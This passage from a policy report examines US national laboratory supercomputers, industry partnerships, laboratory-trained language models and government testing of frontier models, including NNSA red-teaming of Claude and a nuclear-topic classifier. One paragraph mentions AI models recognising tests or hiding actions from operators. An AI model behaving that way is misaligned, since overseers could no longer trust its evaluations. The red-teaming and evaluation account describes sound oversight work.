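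The machines running in late 2026 cannot account for it. El Capitan and Frontier reach about 64% and 66% of their theoretical 64-bit peaks in the ranking test, according to TechRadar, which puts those peaks at about 2.8 and 2 exaflops. Even if Aurora's peak matched Frontier's and all three machines sped up by a factor of 126 at low precision, as the newer Lux does, they would total only about 860 exaflops, and Lux adds 40. That factor is far too high, since Frontier's 16-bit peak is only about seven times its 64-bit peak.

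So at least three-quarters of the 4 zettaflops must come from elsewhere. Equinox and Solstice would supply 2,200 exaflops by NVIDIA's counting method. Much of the rest could come from the Vera Rubin machines at Berkeley and Los Alamos, because NVIDIA (2026) rates one rack of up to 144 of their GPUs at more than 7 exaflops for AI. Unless the department counted rented cloud computers as its own, most of the capacity in the 4-zettaflop figure did not exist in late 2026.

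The power figure is hard to reconcile with that fleet. Solstice alone would draw 200 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*, or 2 kilowatts per GPU including supporting equipment. At the same rate, Equinox would draw 20 MW, leaving 10 MW for all the other machines, which is less than Frontier uses by itself. Perhaps the department counted Solstice's speed but not its power, or used different lists of machines for the two totals.

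Power gives a cruder but steadier comparison with companies, because it doesn't depend on the numerical precision used to quote performance. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 MW. That is about four times the department's figure for all its supercomputers.

The department's combined computing power would also be less useful than one company cluster of equal speed, because a training run needs very fast connections among its chips. The laboratories' machines are in different states and use chips from different makers. They could work on separate models or tests at the same time, but they couldn't usefully combine on one frontier training run.

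### How scientists share the machines

Frontier and Aurora are "user facilities", which scientists from universities, companies and other laboratories can use for free if they publish their results. More than half the computing time goes to the winners of an annual competition called INCITE, in which panels of scientists judge each proposal's merit and whether it needs such a large machine. Another competition allocates time to the department's own priorities, and the facilities' directors reserve some for smaller or urgent projects. El Capitan is used mainly for the nuclear weapons programme.

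Winners receive a budget of node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. They submit jobs to a queue, and scheduling software decides when each job runs. A large project may use the whole machine for some hours, but rarely for weeks.

Suppose an AI project won 5% of Frontier's time for a year, which would be a large award. At one-third utilisation, it would have about 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than the model with 100 billion weights requires but only 1.5% of the estimate for Grok 4.

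Lux's users get much less computing than its specification suggests. Its roughly 500 nodes would supply about 4.4 million node-hours if they ran nonstop for a year, but Oak Ridge offers 3.5 million. Half of those go to the Genesis Mission, providing its scientists with about 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year at one-third of peak 8-bit speed. Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take about six years of the Genesis half, and the fusion, materials and river-forecasting projects that already have time on Lux would have to stop in the meantime.

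Officials could give an urgent AI project priority over all other users. Physicists and climate scientists who already suspect that AI is taking their budgets would then lose computing time, and a training run of several months would make the loss obvious. A test that needs a few nodes for a week is much easier to fit in, and a facility director could probably grant it time from the reserve.

Getting permission to use a public supercomputer can take longer than the work itself. When Argonne asked for advice on a new AI supercomputing centre in 2026, CASC (2026), a coalition of academic computing centres, replied that even a top-specification machine fails its users if the path onto it is "slow, opaque". An annual proposal round is no use to anyone examining a model shortly before its release.

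Secrecy requirements further limit which machines can be used. Lux has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled software and data. Oak Ridge plans to add a stricter level for certain military and medical data, but neither level covers classified information. A test that uses real nuclear weapons secrets has to run on an NNSA machine, where it competes with weapons work for computing time.

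### Who pays and who gets the time

The department traditionally buys a supercomputer from a manufacturer and installs it at a laboratory, which runs it for its scientific users. Oak Ridge is getting Discovery this way, according to Electronics360.

Lux, by contrast, is a joint investment by AMD and the department. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which built the servers, contributed $37 million in kind. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025) reports that Oracle's cloud infrastructure also has a part in the system. The $1 billion that the partners announced covers both Lux and Discovery. The companies design, build and help finance the machines, and the laboratory houses and runs them. Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again* notes that the companies also gain a place to test their next designs.

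In return, AMD can use the half of Lux that does not go to Genesis. It will run its own development and testing there and offer some of the time to public or private partners who pay the department's standard rate. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months. At one-third of peak 8-bit throughput, that is about 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a commercial customer could train a respectable language model on a machine in a national laboratory.

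A government testing body could buy time in the same way. The minimum purchase equals about 40 nodes running continuously for six months, enough to run 40 copies of a trillion-weight model at once. Oak Ridge operates the whole machine for the department, so laboratory staff, not AMD's, would look after the weights.

Much less is known about Equinox and Solstice. In October 2025 Argonne announced "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry" without giving the shares. Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located or what research it was for. The department's general agreements with the two suppliers under Genesis are loose. Oracle's is non-binding and NVIDIA's is a memorandum of understanding (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*).

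In July 2026, Argonne asked companies and universities how they might help build a centre with 100,000 GPUs, which NVIDIA had agreed to supply as an "anchor partner". Smith (2026), in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*, reports that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private money over 18 months. Smith's description of the request does not mention Solstice, but the site, chip supplier and number of GPUs are the same, so Argonne is probably seeking investors for that project.

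The $6 billion is about five times the $1.2 billion that both chambers of Congress refused for the department's new AI and quantum office. Argonne wants to avoid using taxpayers' money for most of the centre, and asked to hear from organisations that might "use, co-fund, sponsor or reserve" some of its capacity, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). It also asked how to govern the centre and divide computing time. Investors who put up $6 billion will expect most of it back, presumably by selling time on the machine, and the government's share of Solstice could easily be smaller than its half of Lux.

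Companies also offer computing capacity outside the laboratories. Oracle offered the department immediate use of NVIDIA GPUs in its own cloud. Microsoft pledged $60 million to Genesis: $40 million in credit for its cloud and AI services over three years, and $20 million in engineering and other support. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, calls this "a mere drop in the bucket". Credits can help a project meet a temporary rise in demand for computing, but a government examining one of Microsoft's own models would not want to do so on Microsoft's computers.

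### What dependence on chip makers means

AMD, Intel and NVIDIA supply the GPUs for every machine in the table, and HPE or Dell builds most of the systems around them. When the government owns a machine, it can still decide who uses it and disconnect it from outside networks. A chip maker in a dispute with the government could not easily switch off a computer in a locked hall at Livermore.

After a laboratory buys a supercomputer, it still depends on the suppliers for spare parts, software fixes and, after some years, a successor. In 2022, as the deadline for the TOP500 list approached, the new Frontier machine ran at only about half the expected speed, and Atchley's team held daily calls with HPE and AMD to find out why. Changing one line of software fixed the problem. Oak Ridge's supercomputing staff are among the most experienced in the world, but they still needed the suppliers' engineers.

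Software also ties a laboratory to its supplier. Argonne plans to develop models on Equinox and Solstice with NVIDIA's training and inference programs, and moving such work to AMD's chips takes time and skill. In October 2026 NVIDIA promised $1 billion over five years for American research, quantum computing and the national laboratories. Lilly (2026) argues in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* that the money ensures that the next generation of scientists will build mainly on NVIDIA's products. The money may still be useful to them.

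The department has spread the risk somewhat by buying from several suppliers. Oak Ridge and Livermore use AMD, Los Alamos and Berkeley have chosen NVIDIA, and Argonne has machines from Intel and NVIDIA. If one supplier fell behind or raised its prices, the department could turn to another for the next machine. The laboratories also have some influence over designs. Los Alamos worked with NVIDIA on processors with the fast memory that its simulations need, and AMD describes the chip for Discovery as purpose-built for science and "sovereign AI", according to Verdict.

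Suppliers often use the word "sovereign", as Oracle's chief executive did when describing the Argonne machines. In the industry, it generally means that a country keeps control of its own data and computers, even if it buys every part from the same company that supplies everyone else.

Dependence on chip makers does less harm to a test than dependence on OpenAI or Anthropic, which are among the companies whose models officials most want to examine. But AI developers are among the largest customers of NVIDIA and AMD, and Oracle rents computing to OpenAI, so all three suppliers would lose sales if a finding led the government to restrict large models. It is hard to see how a chip maker could distort a test on a machine that laboratory staff run. It could more plausibly influence how soon the next machine arrives, since a supplier with more orders than chips has to choose which orders to fill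 first.

### Whether the partnerships are a good bargain

The department's main argument for sharing the investment and the computing power is that it can bring machines into use faster. Lux supports this, because it opened just over a year after its announcement, while Discovery, which the partners announced on the same day, will not admit users until 2029. But Lux uses chips and servers that AMD and HPE were already selling, and Discovery depends on a later generation, so an ordinary purchase of existing equipment might have been about as quick. Equinox, another partnership using existing chips, missed its target date.

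The argument from cost is stronger. Congress has shown no sign of paying for 100,000 GPUs, and even a quarter of the time on a machine that size would give government scientists several times the computing that all of Frontier offers. GPUs also become outdated quickly, so a laboratory that waited for an appropriation to buy its own machine could end up with one that AI developers had already moved on from.

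Under the terms, however, the public programme for which the department built Lux cannot use half of the machine, and Lux's chip supplier is also one of its tenants, an arrangement TechRadar calls "a trade-off worth watching as Genesis Mission demand grows". A machine that depends on paying customers is hard to free up in an emergency. If officials needed most of Solstice for a month to investigate a dangerous model, the model's developer might well be one of the customers who had reserved time on it.

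This matters more for larger machines. Argonne's minimum of $6 billion for 100,000 GPUs works out to at least $60,000 per GPU, including its share of the buildings and equipment, if the first phase includes all of the GPUs. At that price, a machine as large as Lux would cost about $240 million, less than the department awarded in its first round of Genesis grants. The government could afford to own a computer of that size and reserve it for testing. It would need a much larger appropriation to own one large enough to train frontier models.

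Argonne has not yet settled the rules for its new centre, so the department can still ask for the right to take over part of the machine at short notice. Investors would accept that clause more readily before they put in $6 billion than after.

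## Which AI models the laboratories train and which they borrow

The laboratories' supercomputers are too slow to repeat a frontier training run quickly enough to be useful, but they could train a respectable language model in a few weeks. There is no public sign that a laboratory has done so. Scientists have used the machines to train specialised models and a few small language models, but they rely heavily on companies for general-purpose AI.

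### How Oak Ridge split up a trillion-weight model

In 2023 it was still uncertain how well Frontier could train a very large language model, because the standard training software was written for NVIDIA's chips and Frontier uses AMD's. Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues adapted the software with help from AMD and tried it on a model with a trillion weights (*Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, 2023).

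Training such a model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory, because the computer has to store information about the adjustments as well as the weights themselves. Each of Frontier's GPU units has only 64 gigabytes. The team therefore spread each copy of the model over 512 units:

- The eight units in a node shared the work of each layer (one of the successive stages of calculation in a model). They had to combine their results after every layer, and the links inside a node are faster than those between nodes.
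- Each node held two of the model's 128 layers, so text passed through 64 nodes in turn, as on an assembly line.
- Further copies of the model ran side by side on different text, and the software combined their adjustments.

An assembly line wastes time while it fills and empties. The ratio of idle time to working time is roughly the number of stages divided by the number of pieces of text in a batch, or about 4% with 64 stages and 1,600 pieces. Each unit reached 6.1 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, 32% of its peak. The team could run six copies on 3,072 units without losing efficiency.

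The team measured this speed over only ten weight updates because it was not trying to produce a finished model. Training the model on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 20 years on the 3,072 units.

Using all of Frontier would shorten the training time, but the batch, which is the text the model reads between adjustments, could become too large. The machine has room for 147 copies of the model. If each copy got 1,600 pieces of 2,048 tokens, the batch would be about 480 million tokens. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of for an open-source model was 16 million tokens, and they warned that very large batches can make training fail. But a batch of 16 million tokens would give each copy only about 54 pieces, leaving the units idle more than half the time. A utilisation of one-third is therefore realistic for part of Frontier, but probably too high for a trillion-weight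 model on the whole machine unless engineers divide the model differently. The estimate of three years and four months for a frontier run on Frontier therefore looks optimistic.

### Small language models on Aurora

*Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a family of models called Mula on Argonne's Aurora supercomputer, two of them on 4 trillion tokens each.

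Most of the Mula models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Mula-7B-A1B has 6.9 billion weights in total, but its router picks only 8 of 64 experts, so about 1.3 billion weights are active for each token. The rule of thumb for training compute, 6 × weights × tokens, counts only these active weights.

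Two of the six operations compute the model's prediction, and the other four compute how to adjust the weight. For Mula-7B-A1B, the rule gives 6 × 1.3 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹², or about 3 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 1/16,000 of the 5 × 10²⁶ estimated for Grok 4.

The Intel team compared this mixture-of-experts model with Mula-1B, a conventional model with 1.3 billion weights. Both took the same amount of computing, but the mixture-of-experts model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests, compared with 60.3% for Mula-1B. OLMoE, the Allen Institute for AI model whose design and training text the team had borrowed, averaged 68.5%. The similar score was good evidence that the team's own software worked correctly.

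The team also built versions with 20, 100 and 220 billion weights, but trained each on only 100 billion tokens. By the same rule, the largest, with 10 billion active weights, received about a fifth as much training compute as Mula-7B-A1B. The team built it to show that the method scales. Efficiency stayed at about 90% when the team went from 384 to 12,288 GPU tiles (each Aurora GPU has two), so 32 times as many tiles did about 29 times as much work. Even the largest test used less than a tenth of Aurora, and the two long runs used about 2.4%.

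Hardware can break during long runs, so the team's software keeps spare nodes ready and restarts the run when a node crashes. The software also checks every tile for invalid numbers, because a node can keep running while producing them, and they then spread into the weights and ruin the saved copies.

All four authors work at an Intel research laboratory in India, and they thank Argonne for access to Aurora and for its support. The Mula runs show that a national laboratory's machine can train language models, but Intel, which made the chips, gained much of the experience.

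Argonne's own language model, AuroraGPT, is a pilot project for the general-purpose scientific models that FASST envisioned (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *AuroraGPT*). In a May 2025 presentation, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (2025) reported that the team had trained a model with 7 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens. The team planned to scale from 8 billion weights to 400 billion or more, but it is unclear whether Argonne has trained any of the larger models. Training a conventional model with 400 billion weights on the same amount of text would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is well within the laboratories' computing capacity.

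### What it took to train Apertus

Switzerland has already trained a model on that scale with a public supercomputer, Alps. Its national supercomputing centre and the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed Apertus, a language model whose larger version has 70 billion weights. They released it in September 2025 with the training code and full details of the data. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the centre's engineers completed the training run.

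Training the larger version took over 6 million GPU-hours. Each GPU processed 723 tokens per second once the run was stable. At that rate, training would have covered about 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens and used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The true figure may differ somewhat because the early runs were slower and less steady.

| Model | Machine | Total weights (active weights) | Tokens | Training FLOP | Times smaller than 5 × 10²⁶ |
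|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-220B-A10B | Aurora | 220 billion (10 billion) | 100 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 83,000 |
| Mula-7B-A1B | Aurora | 6.9 billion (1.3 billion) | 4 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 16,000 |
| AuroraGPT-7B | Aurora | 7 billion (7 billion) | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 6,000 |
| Apertus-70B | Alps | 70 billion (70 billion) | About 16 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ | 76 |

Training Apertus took about 200 times as much computing as training Mula-7B-A1B. Frontier could complete a run the size of Apertus's in about 16 days at one-third utilisation, or in about a month at one-sixth. A shortage of computing therefore doesn't explain why no American national laboratory has published a comparable model.

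Most of what went wrong at the Swiss centre had little to do with the model's design:

- A bug in Linux, which the GPU driver could trigger, kept crashing nodes. Programmers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest Linux version validated for Alps still contained it. The engineers worked around it by patching NVIDIA's driver.
- An NVIDIA program that prepares code for the GPUs failed now and then at startup. On thousands of GPUs, at least one failure was almost certain, so large jobs rarely started. The engineers replaced the faulty part with a newer version.
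- Linux filled some of the GPUs' memory with copies of recently used files and did not clear them. The engineers deleted these files before each job and rejected any node with less than 90% of its GPU memory free.
- Other scientists' jobs slowed the shared storage, and training speed varied from run to run. It became much steadier after the engineers moved the training text to faster drives.

Some problems came from outside the machine. Researchers sent so many requests to websites that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Some of the requests checked whether the owners allowed AI training on their text. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to outside services too. A storm also interrupted the lake-water cooling.

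The core of the campaign lasted about eight months, including roughly three for the main training run. Of the paper's 23 authors, 12 belong to the computing centre, three to HPE and one to NVIDIA, which suggests that the work depended heavily on system engineers and suppliers. The centre also moved nodes from one group of users to another to meet the release deadline.

Oak Ridge and Argonne employ engineers with similar skills, so either could probably do the same. But someone would have to reserve thousands of GPUs for one project for weeks or months, and the department has put most of its modelling effort elsewhere.

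### What the Genesis teams are building

That effort runs largely through the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, which supports the Genesis Mission's model teams. Rick Stevens of Argonne directs ModCon and also leads AuroraGPT. The $30 million award to Argonne that Zhang reported in December 2025 appears to be for ModCon.

The Department of Energy's *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 early teams, all working on scientific or technical problems such as fusion, nuclear power plants, combustion and the power grid. Many models for such problems learn from measurements and simulations rather than ordinary text. An earlier example is *AERIS* (2025), a model for predicting weather and climate, which scientists trained on Aurora.

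ModCon provides shared tools to these teams. According to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), one group works on "self-improving models". The software detects when new experimental data no longer match a model's predictions and then retrains the model.

Another group works on safety and security, and its plans are more relevant to oversight than the Genesis order suggests. It is developing AI agents that inspect a team's model. One agent compiles a file on the model from its code, weights and sample answers, while others estimate how uncertain its predictions are, attack it or help defend it. When ModCon asked its teams for their most important research needs, five named adversarial evaluation, the same number that named help with writing code. However, the group's job is to protect the mission's own scientific models.

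The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's page *Genesis Mission* lists "frontier-class AI models and autonomous agents" first among the mission's five pillars. ModCon's first release, in October 2026, was much more modest: Genesis Agent Skills, which ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) describes as a free collection of instructions and workflows that help AI coding tools with scientific work. The coding tools come from companies or open-source projects.

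### What computing alone does not supply

The department plans to have its own large language model, but a company will train it. Arcee AI, an American company that specialises in open-weight models, will develop Genesis-Science-1, a model of roughly a trillion weights for scientific work. According to Arcee AI (2026), the company will find the computing, prepare the data and do the pretraining and post-training, while laboratory scientists will provide research material, choose representative tasks and judge the results. The model will build on the next generation of Trinity, the company's own series, and the company promises to release the weights before the end of 2026 (Arcee AI, *Genesis-Science-1*, 2026).

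The Department of Energy owns Frontier and Aurora, but it asked Arcee, a small company, to find computing. Arcee has experience training large models, which the laboratories mostly lack. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the company worked up to a 400-billion-weight model in six months.

The laboratories are strongest in data. They hold decades of measurements, simulation results and old scientific code, including failed runs that rarely appear in publications. They still need general text, and they can't use every paper they can read. Thakur, one of AuroraGPT's leaders, lists about 100 million scientific papers among its sources but notes that the team has to respect copyright.

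Reinforcement learning is harder to organise. In this part of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Each task needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones. The Department of Energy asked for tasks, scoring guides and programs that check answers when it opened its open-model programme to contributors in August 2026. The first applications were due on 25 August and the finished material on 14 September, so contributors who had not already prepared material had very little time to produce it.

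The Swiss engineers had trouble with reinforcement learning even after they had solved the problems of pretraining. The software has to run many copies of the model while training them, and researchers had seldom used it on such large machines. One bug sometimes made programs on the same node choose the same communication channel and crash. The chance of this was about 0.6% on one node, but if nodes fail independently, the chance of at least one failure across 256 nodes is about 78%. Coles and colleagues found and fixed the bug, but rebuilding the software package could take eight to ten hours, so testing a correction often took a whole working day.

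Solving these problems takes people with experience of them, and AI companies pay them far more than a laboratory can. Suppliers' engineers fill part of the gap, as they did on Frontier, Aurora and Alps. They know a great deal about keeping chips in use but not necessarily about training a model to reason or refuse requests.

A company whose assistant has millions of users can also see where it fails and how people try to misuse it, and use both in the next round of training. A laboratory's users are mostly scientists with legitimate questions, so their feedback could make a model better at physics but would teach the laboratory little about how a criminal would phrase a request.

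### Company models in daily use

Laboratory scientists have several ways to use company-built models for everyday work. In May 2026 Argonne opened a service that lets researchers across the country query language models on Aurora and two smaller machines, according to Nextgov's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026). TechIntelPro's *Argonne Launches AI Inference Service for Open Science* (2026) lists the open-weight models Gemma from Google, Llama from Meta and GPT-OSS from OpenAI among the choices, along with AuroraGPT.

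The Genesis platform also offers frontier models through what the department calls a Model Access Gateway. In a video that officials showed at a 2026 summit, the narrator says, "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working" (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes the event). Users don't have to go through purchasing procedures.

The degree of dependence differs with the location of the weights:

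| Arrangement | Examples | Where the weights are | Who can end the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own model | AuroraGPT | Laboratory machines | The laboratory or the department |
| Open-weight model | Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS at Argonne | Laboratory machines | The laboratory or the department; the developer can't recall the files |
| Closed model installed at a laboratory | OpenAI models at Los Alamos | Laboratory machines, under an agreement | The government, or the company as far as the agreement allows |
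| Closed model as an online service | Claude and Gemini | The company's or a cloud provider's servers | The company, the cloud provider or the government |

Some tools combine a laboratory's supercomputer with a company's models. Oak Ridge has used AlphaEvolve, Google's agent for improving computer programs, with its Frontier supercomputer. Frontier can run and time the programs that the agent proposes, but Google's Gemini models write them.

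Because the closed model runs at Los Alamos, the laboratory doesn't have to send secret questions to OpenAI. But the government has less freedom with it than with an open-weight model, since OpenAI decides whether to provide the next version and can set conditions on altering or studying the current one.

The Genesis teams now use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, in their work. ModCon's tool for preparing data lets scientists use "your favorite" agent and names Claude and OpenAI's Codex first. A note in its April 2026 presentation says that Sonnet, a version of Claude, compiled a table comparing tools that check whether data are ready for AI. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* describes Genesis Skills as "a collection of Claude Code skills", which are add-ons for Anthropic's programming agent. The same page lists "vendor-independent agents" among ModCon's aims. The skills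 are partly compatible with that aim because they follow an open standard and other tools can read them, but they also use features specific to Claude Code.

That choice became riskier in early 2026, when Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over the company's limits on military use of Claude. It is unclear whether the dispute interrupted work at any laboratory, but it did not end the Energy Department's dealings with the company. In April, ModCon still listed Anthropic as a partner and recommended Claude to its teams. If the laboratories had lost access, most could have switched to another company's model within weeks, but they would have had to check again that their workflows gave sound results.

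A company can cause similar trouble without any dispute by retiring a model. A scientist who publishes a result obtained with an online model may be unable to repeat it once the company replaces that version. A laboratory that holds the weights can keep the same version for years, which is part of the department's case for Genesis-Science-1. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports a second agreement with the same aim, in which Reflection AI will supply the laboratories with open-weight models that they can adapt to their own data. When the company announced the deal in May 2026, it had not yet released a frontier open-weight model.

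Relying on companies' models is mostly tolerable for science, but it creates a problem for oversight. If a laboratory tests Claude and also uses Claude to write the test software and summarise the results, an error or bias in the model could affect both its behaviour and the laboratory's evaluation of it. The testers could reduce this risk by using another developer's model or an open-weight one for the analysis.

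### Whether building models helps officials understand them

FASST's sponsors expected the government to learn about AI systems by building them, and the Mula results are a small test of that idea. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Mula-1B scored 25.9% after training on 4 trillion tokens, no better than guessing. Mula-7B-A1B, which took the same amount of computing to train, began to improve noticeably around 1 trillion tokens and ended at 47.3%.

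A team that trains such a model can go back to saved copies from before and after an ability emerged. But a team that had trained only Mula-1B would have seen no sign in its scores that a different design would succeed. Scoring answers more finely than right or wrong might have shown progress earlier, though someone would first have to know which ability to look for.

The 220-billion-weight Mula model is even less informative about large models, because its training stopped after a tenth as many tokens as the smaller model needed before its score began to rise. The comparison is rough, since larger models usually learn more from each token. ModCon is preparing guidance on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from its size, data and computing. These formulas are useful for planning a training run, but officials need to know about specific abilities, such as finding flaws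 in software, and the formulas predict those much less reliably.

Using open-weight models is a better way for the laboratories to study large systems than training small ones, because scientists can examine the open-weight models' internal calculations. ModCon has already processed 1.4 billion tokens with the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3 in 35 minutes, using about a fifth of Aurora. That took around 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the same as the billion-token evaluation of a larger model described earlier. The job was this quick even though the GPUs ran at under 2% of the peak speed that *AERIS* gives for them.

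Misha Laskin, Reflection AI's chief executive, told Axios that doing science on a closed model is like doing rocket science without being allowed to take the rocket apart. This is a good argument for open weights in research but a weaker one for oversight, because an official usually wants to know about a particular model, and examining a different company's open model answers only the questions that apply to both.

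Some of the most worrying behaviour depends on abilities that small models don't have, such as working alone for hours, recognising a test or hiding their actions from operators. Researchers can get valuable practice by training a weaker model to misbehave and checking whether their methods catch it. This doesn't show whether a company's newest model misbehaves in the same way, because that depends on the company's own data and post-training.

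Experience training models would help officials most in checking what companies report about how they built a model, a task that gets less attention. The Apertus estimate above needed only the number of GPU-hours, the processing speed and the size of the model. Someone who has managed a large run knows what speeds are realistic, how much time goes into failures and restarts, and what records a developer should have. If a company reported an implausibly small training run, that person could explain why it was implausible and ask for the right logs.

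A training run the size of Apertus's would be enough for this purpose, and Genesis-Science-1 should be larger. But under the current plan, Arcee's engineers will gain most of the experience, while the laboratories' scientists supply material and grade the results. The department could still ask Arcee to include some of these scientists in its training team.

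## How government scientists test frontier models for dangerous capabilities

Government scientists have tested companies' frontier models since 2024 without training comparable models. NNSA and the national laboratories examine whether models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The Commerce Department's testing centre covers cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and draws on the laboratories for expertise. In 2026 the centre took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It published its reports on Chinese models under its previous name, CAISI.

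### The steps of a test

Testers first have to pick a hazard and narrow it down, because "Could this model help someone make a weapon?" is too vague to score. They decide who the person is, what equipment and training that person has, and where they would get stuck without help. For a lone amateur, testers might record only whether the person finishes a task. For someone who needs a certain quantity of a product, they might measure how much of a harmless substitute the person makes.

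The scientists then write questions or tasks. Those about nuclear weapons may themselves be secret, because a well-chosen question reveals which step weapon designers find difficult, and the marking scheme contains the solution. Many tests also need a comparison group, since a model that repeats what any search engine would find adds little danger. The usual measure is uplift, the success rate of people who have the model minus that of similar people who don't.

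Next the testers need the model. Companies train a model to refuse certain requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers, so a test of the public version measures the model and its filters together. Testers want both kinds of protection removed so they can find out what the model itself can do, and usually only the company can arrange that.

Elicitation comes next, and small details change the result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that the developer recommends. To check their setup, the testers first reproduced two of the developer's published scores, because a lower score would have pointed to a mistake.

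Scoring is easy when a computer can check the answer, such as whether a model broke into a test program. It is harder in CAISI's biology test, where other AI models grade each answer for whether the tested model complied with a sensitive request and how much relevant detail it gave, but not for accuracy. A model that invented a detailed procedure would therefore look more dangerous than it was.

AI companies can't judge the accuracy of a model's answers about nuclear weapons as the national laboratories can, because the details that decide whether a design would work are classified. Much of the physics is in textbooks, so a company engineer can tell whether an answer is fluent and agrees with them, but can't tell a workable answer from a plausible one that would fail at the next step. The engineer might also overlook a dull-looking sentence that a weapons scientist would recognize as revealing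 something the government has kept secret for decades.

The last step is reporting, which the same secrecy restricts. NNSA's work with Anthropic shows how the two sides dealt with this.

### NNSA's nuclear tests of Claude

In April 2024 NNSA experts began "red-teaming" Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous information out of the model. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA then moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot programme that was to run until February 2025. The work took place in a top secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

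After a year of these tests, NNSA, the laboratories and the company built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless ones. Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported. Anthropic describes how the partners made it:

1. NNSA used what it had learned from red-teaming to write a list of warning signs, at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
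2. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, some harmful and some harmless, from examples that NNSA supplied.
4. Anthropic ran the classifier on the prompts, and NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier in response and repeated the test.

The artificial prompts solved a problem for both sides, because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations.

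The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, the classifier would have missed about 11 of roughly 219 harmful ones.

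Eighty-one harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would have about a one in twelve chance of passing all 81. In real use, almost every conversation is harmless. If 100,000 people asked Claude about nuclear topics and ten of them wanted a weapon, the classifier would catch nine or ten of them, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would also flag about 1,000 innocent people.

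The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic ran it on a share of Claude's real traffic, flagging people who were discussing nuclear weapons because of news from the Middle East. Another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, then classed these conversations as harmless. The classifier also flagged Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, although professional testers who use deliberately alarming prompts are easier to detect than a careful spy.

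NNSA's role makes the figures more credible than a company's unchecked claim. Still, Anthropic wrote the prompts, ran the test and published the result. It also improved the classifier between rounds, so the final score may be too high if the last round reused earlier prompts.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This goes too far, because a model might help by organising and explaining public material, and the classifier can identify someone seeking a weapon even if the model has had no access to secrets. But her criticism does raise a question that outsiders can't check, which is whether Claude ever gave NNSA's experts an answer that went beyond the textbooks. Anthropic doesn't say, and NNSA,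 which is in a position to know, has good reason to keep it secret.

A dispute over military use then put the partnership at risk. In early 2026, after Anthropic clashed with the Defense Department, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts and uses of that technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It is unclear what the department decided about the nuclear tests, but the order could have ended the government's ability to examine one of the models it most needed to test.

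### The Los Alamos biology study with OpenAI

Governments can guard the materials needed for nuclear weapons, but biological weapons require much less specialized equipment, so a novice's lack of practical skill is one of the main barriers to making them. A written test can't measure that skill well, since a person may understand every instruction and still ruin a sample.

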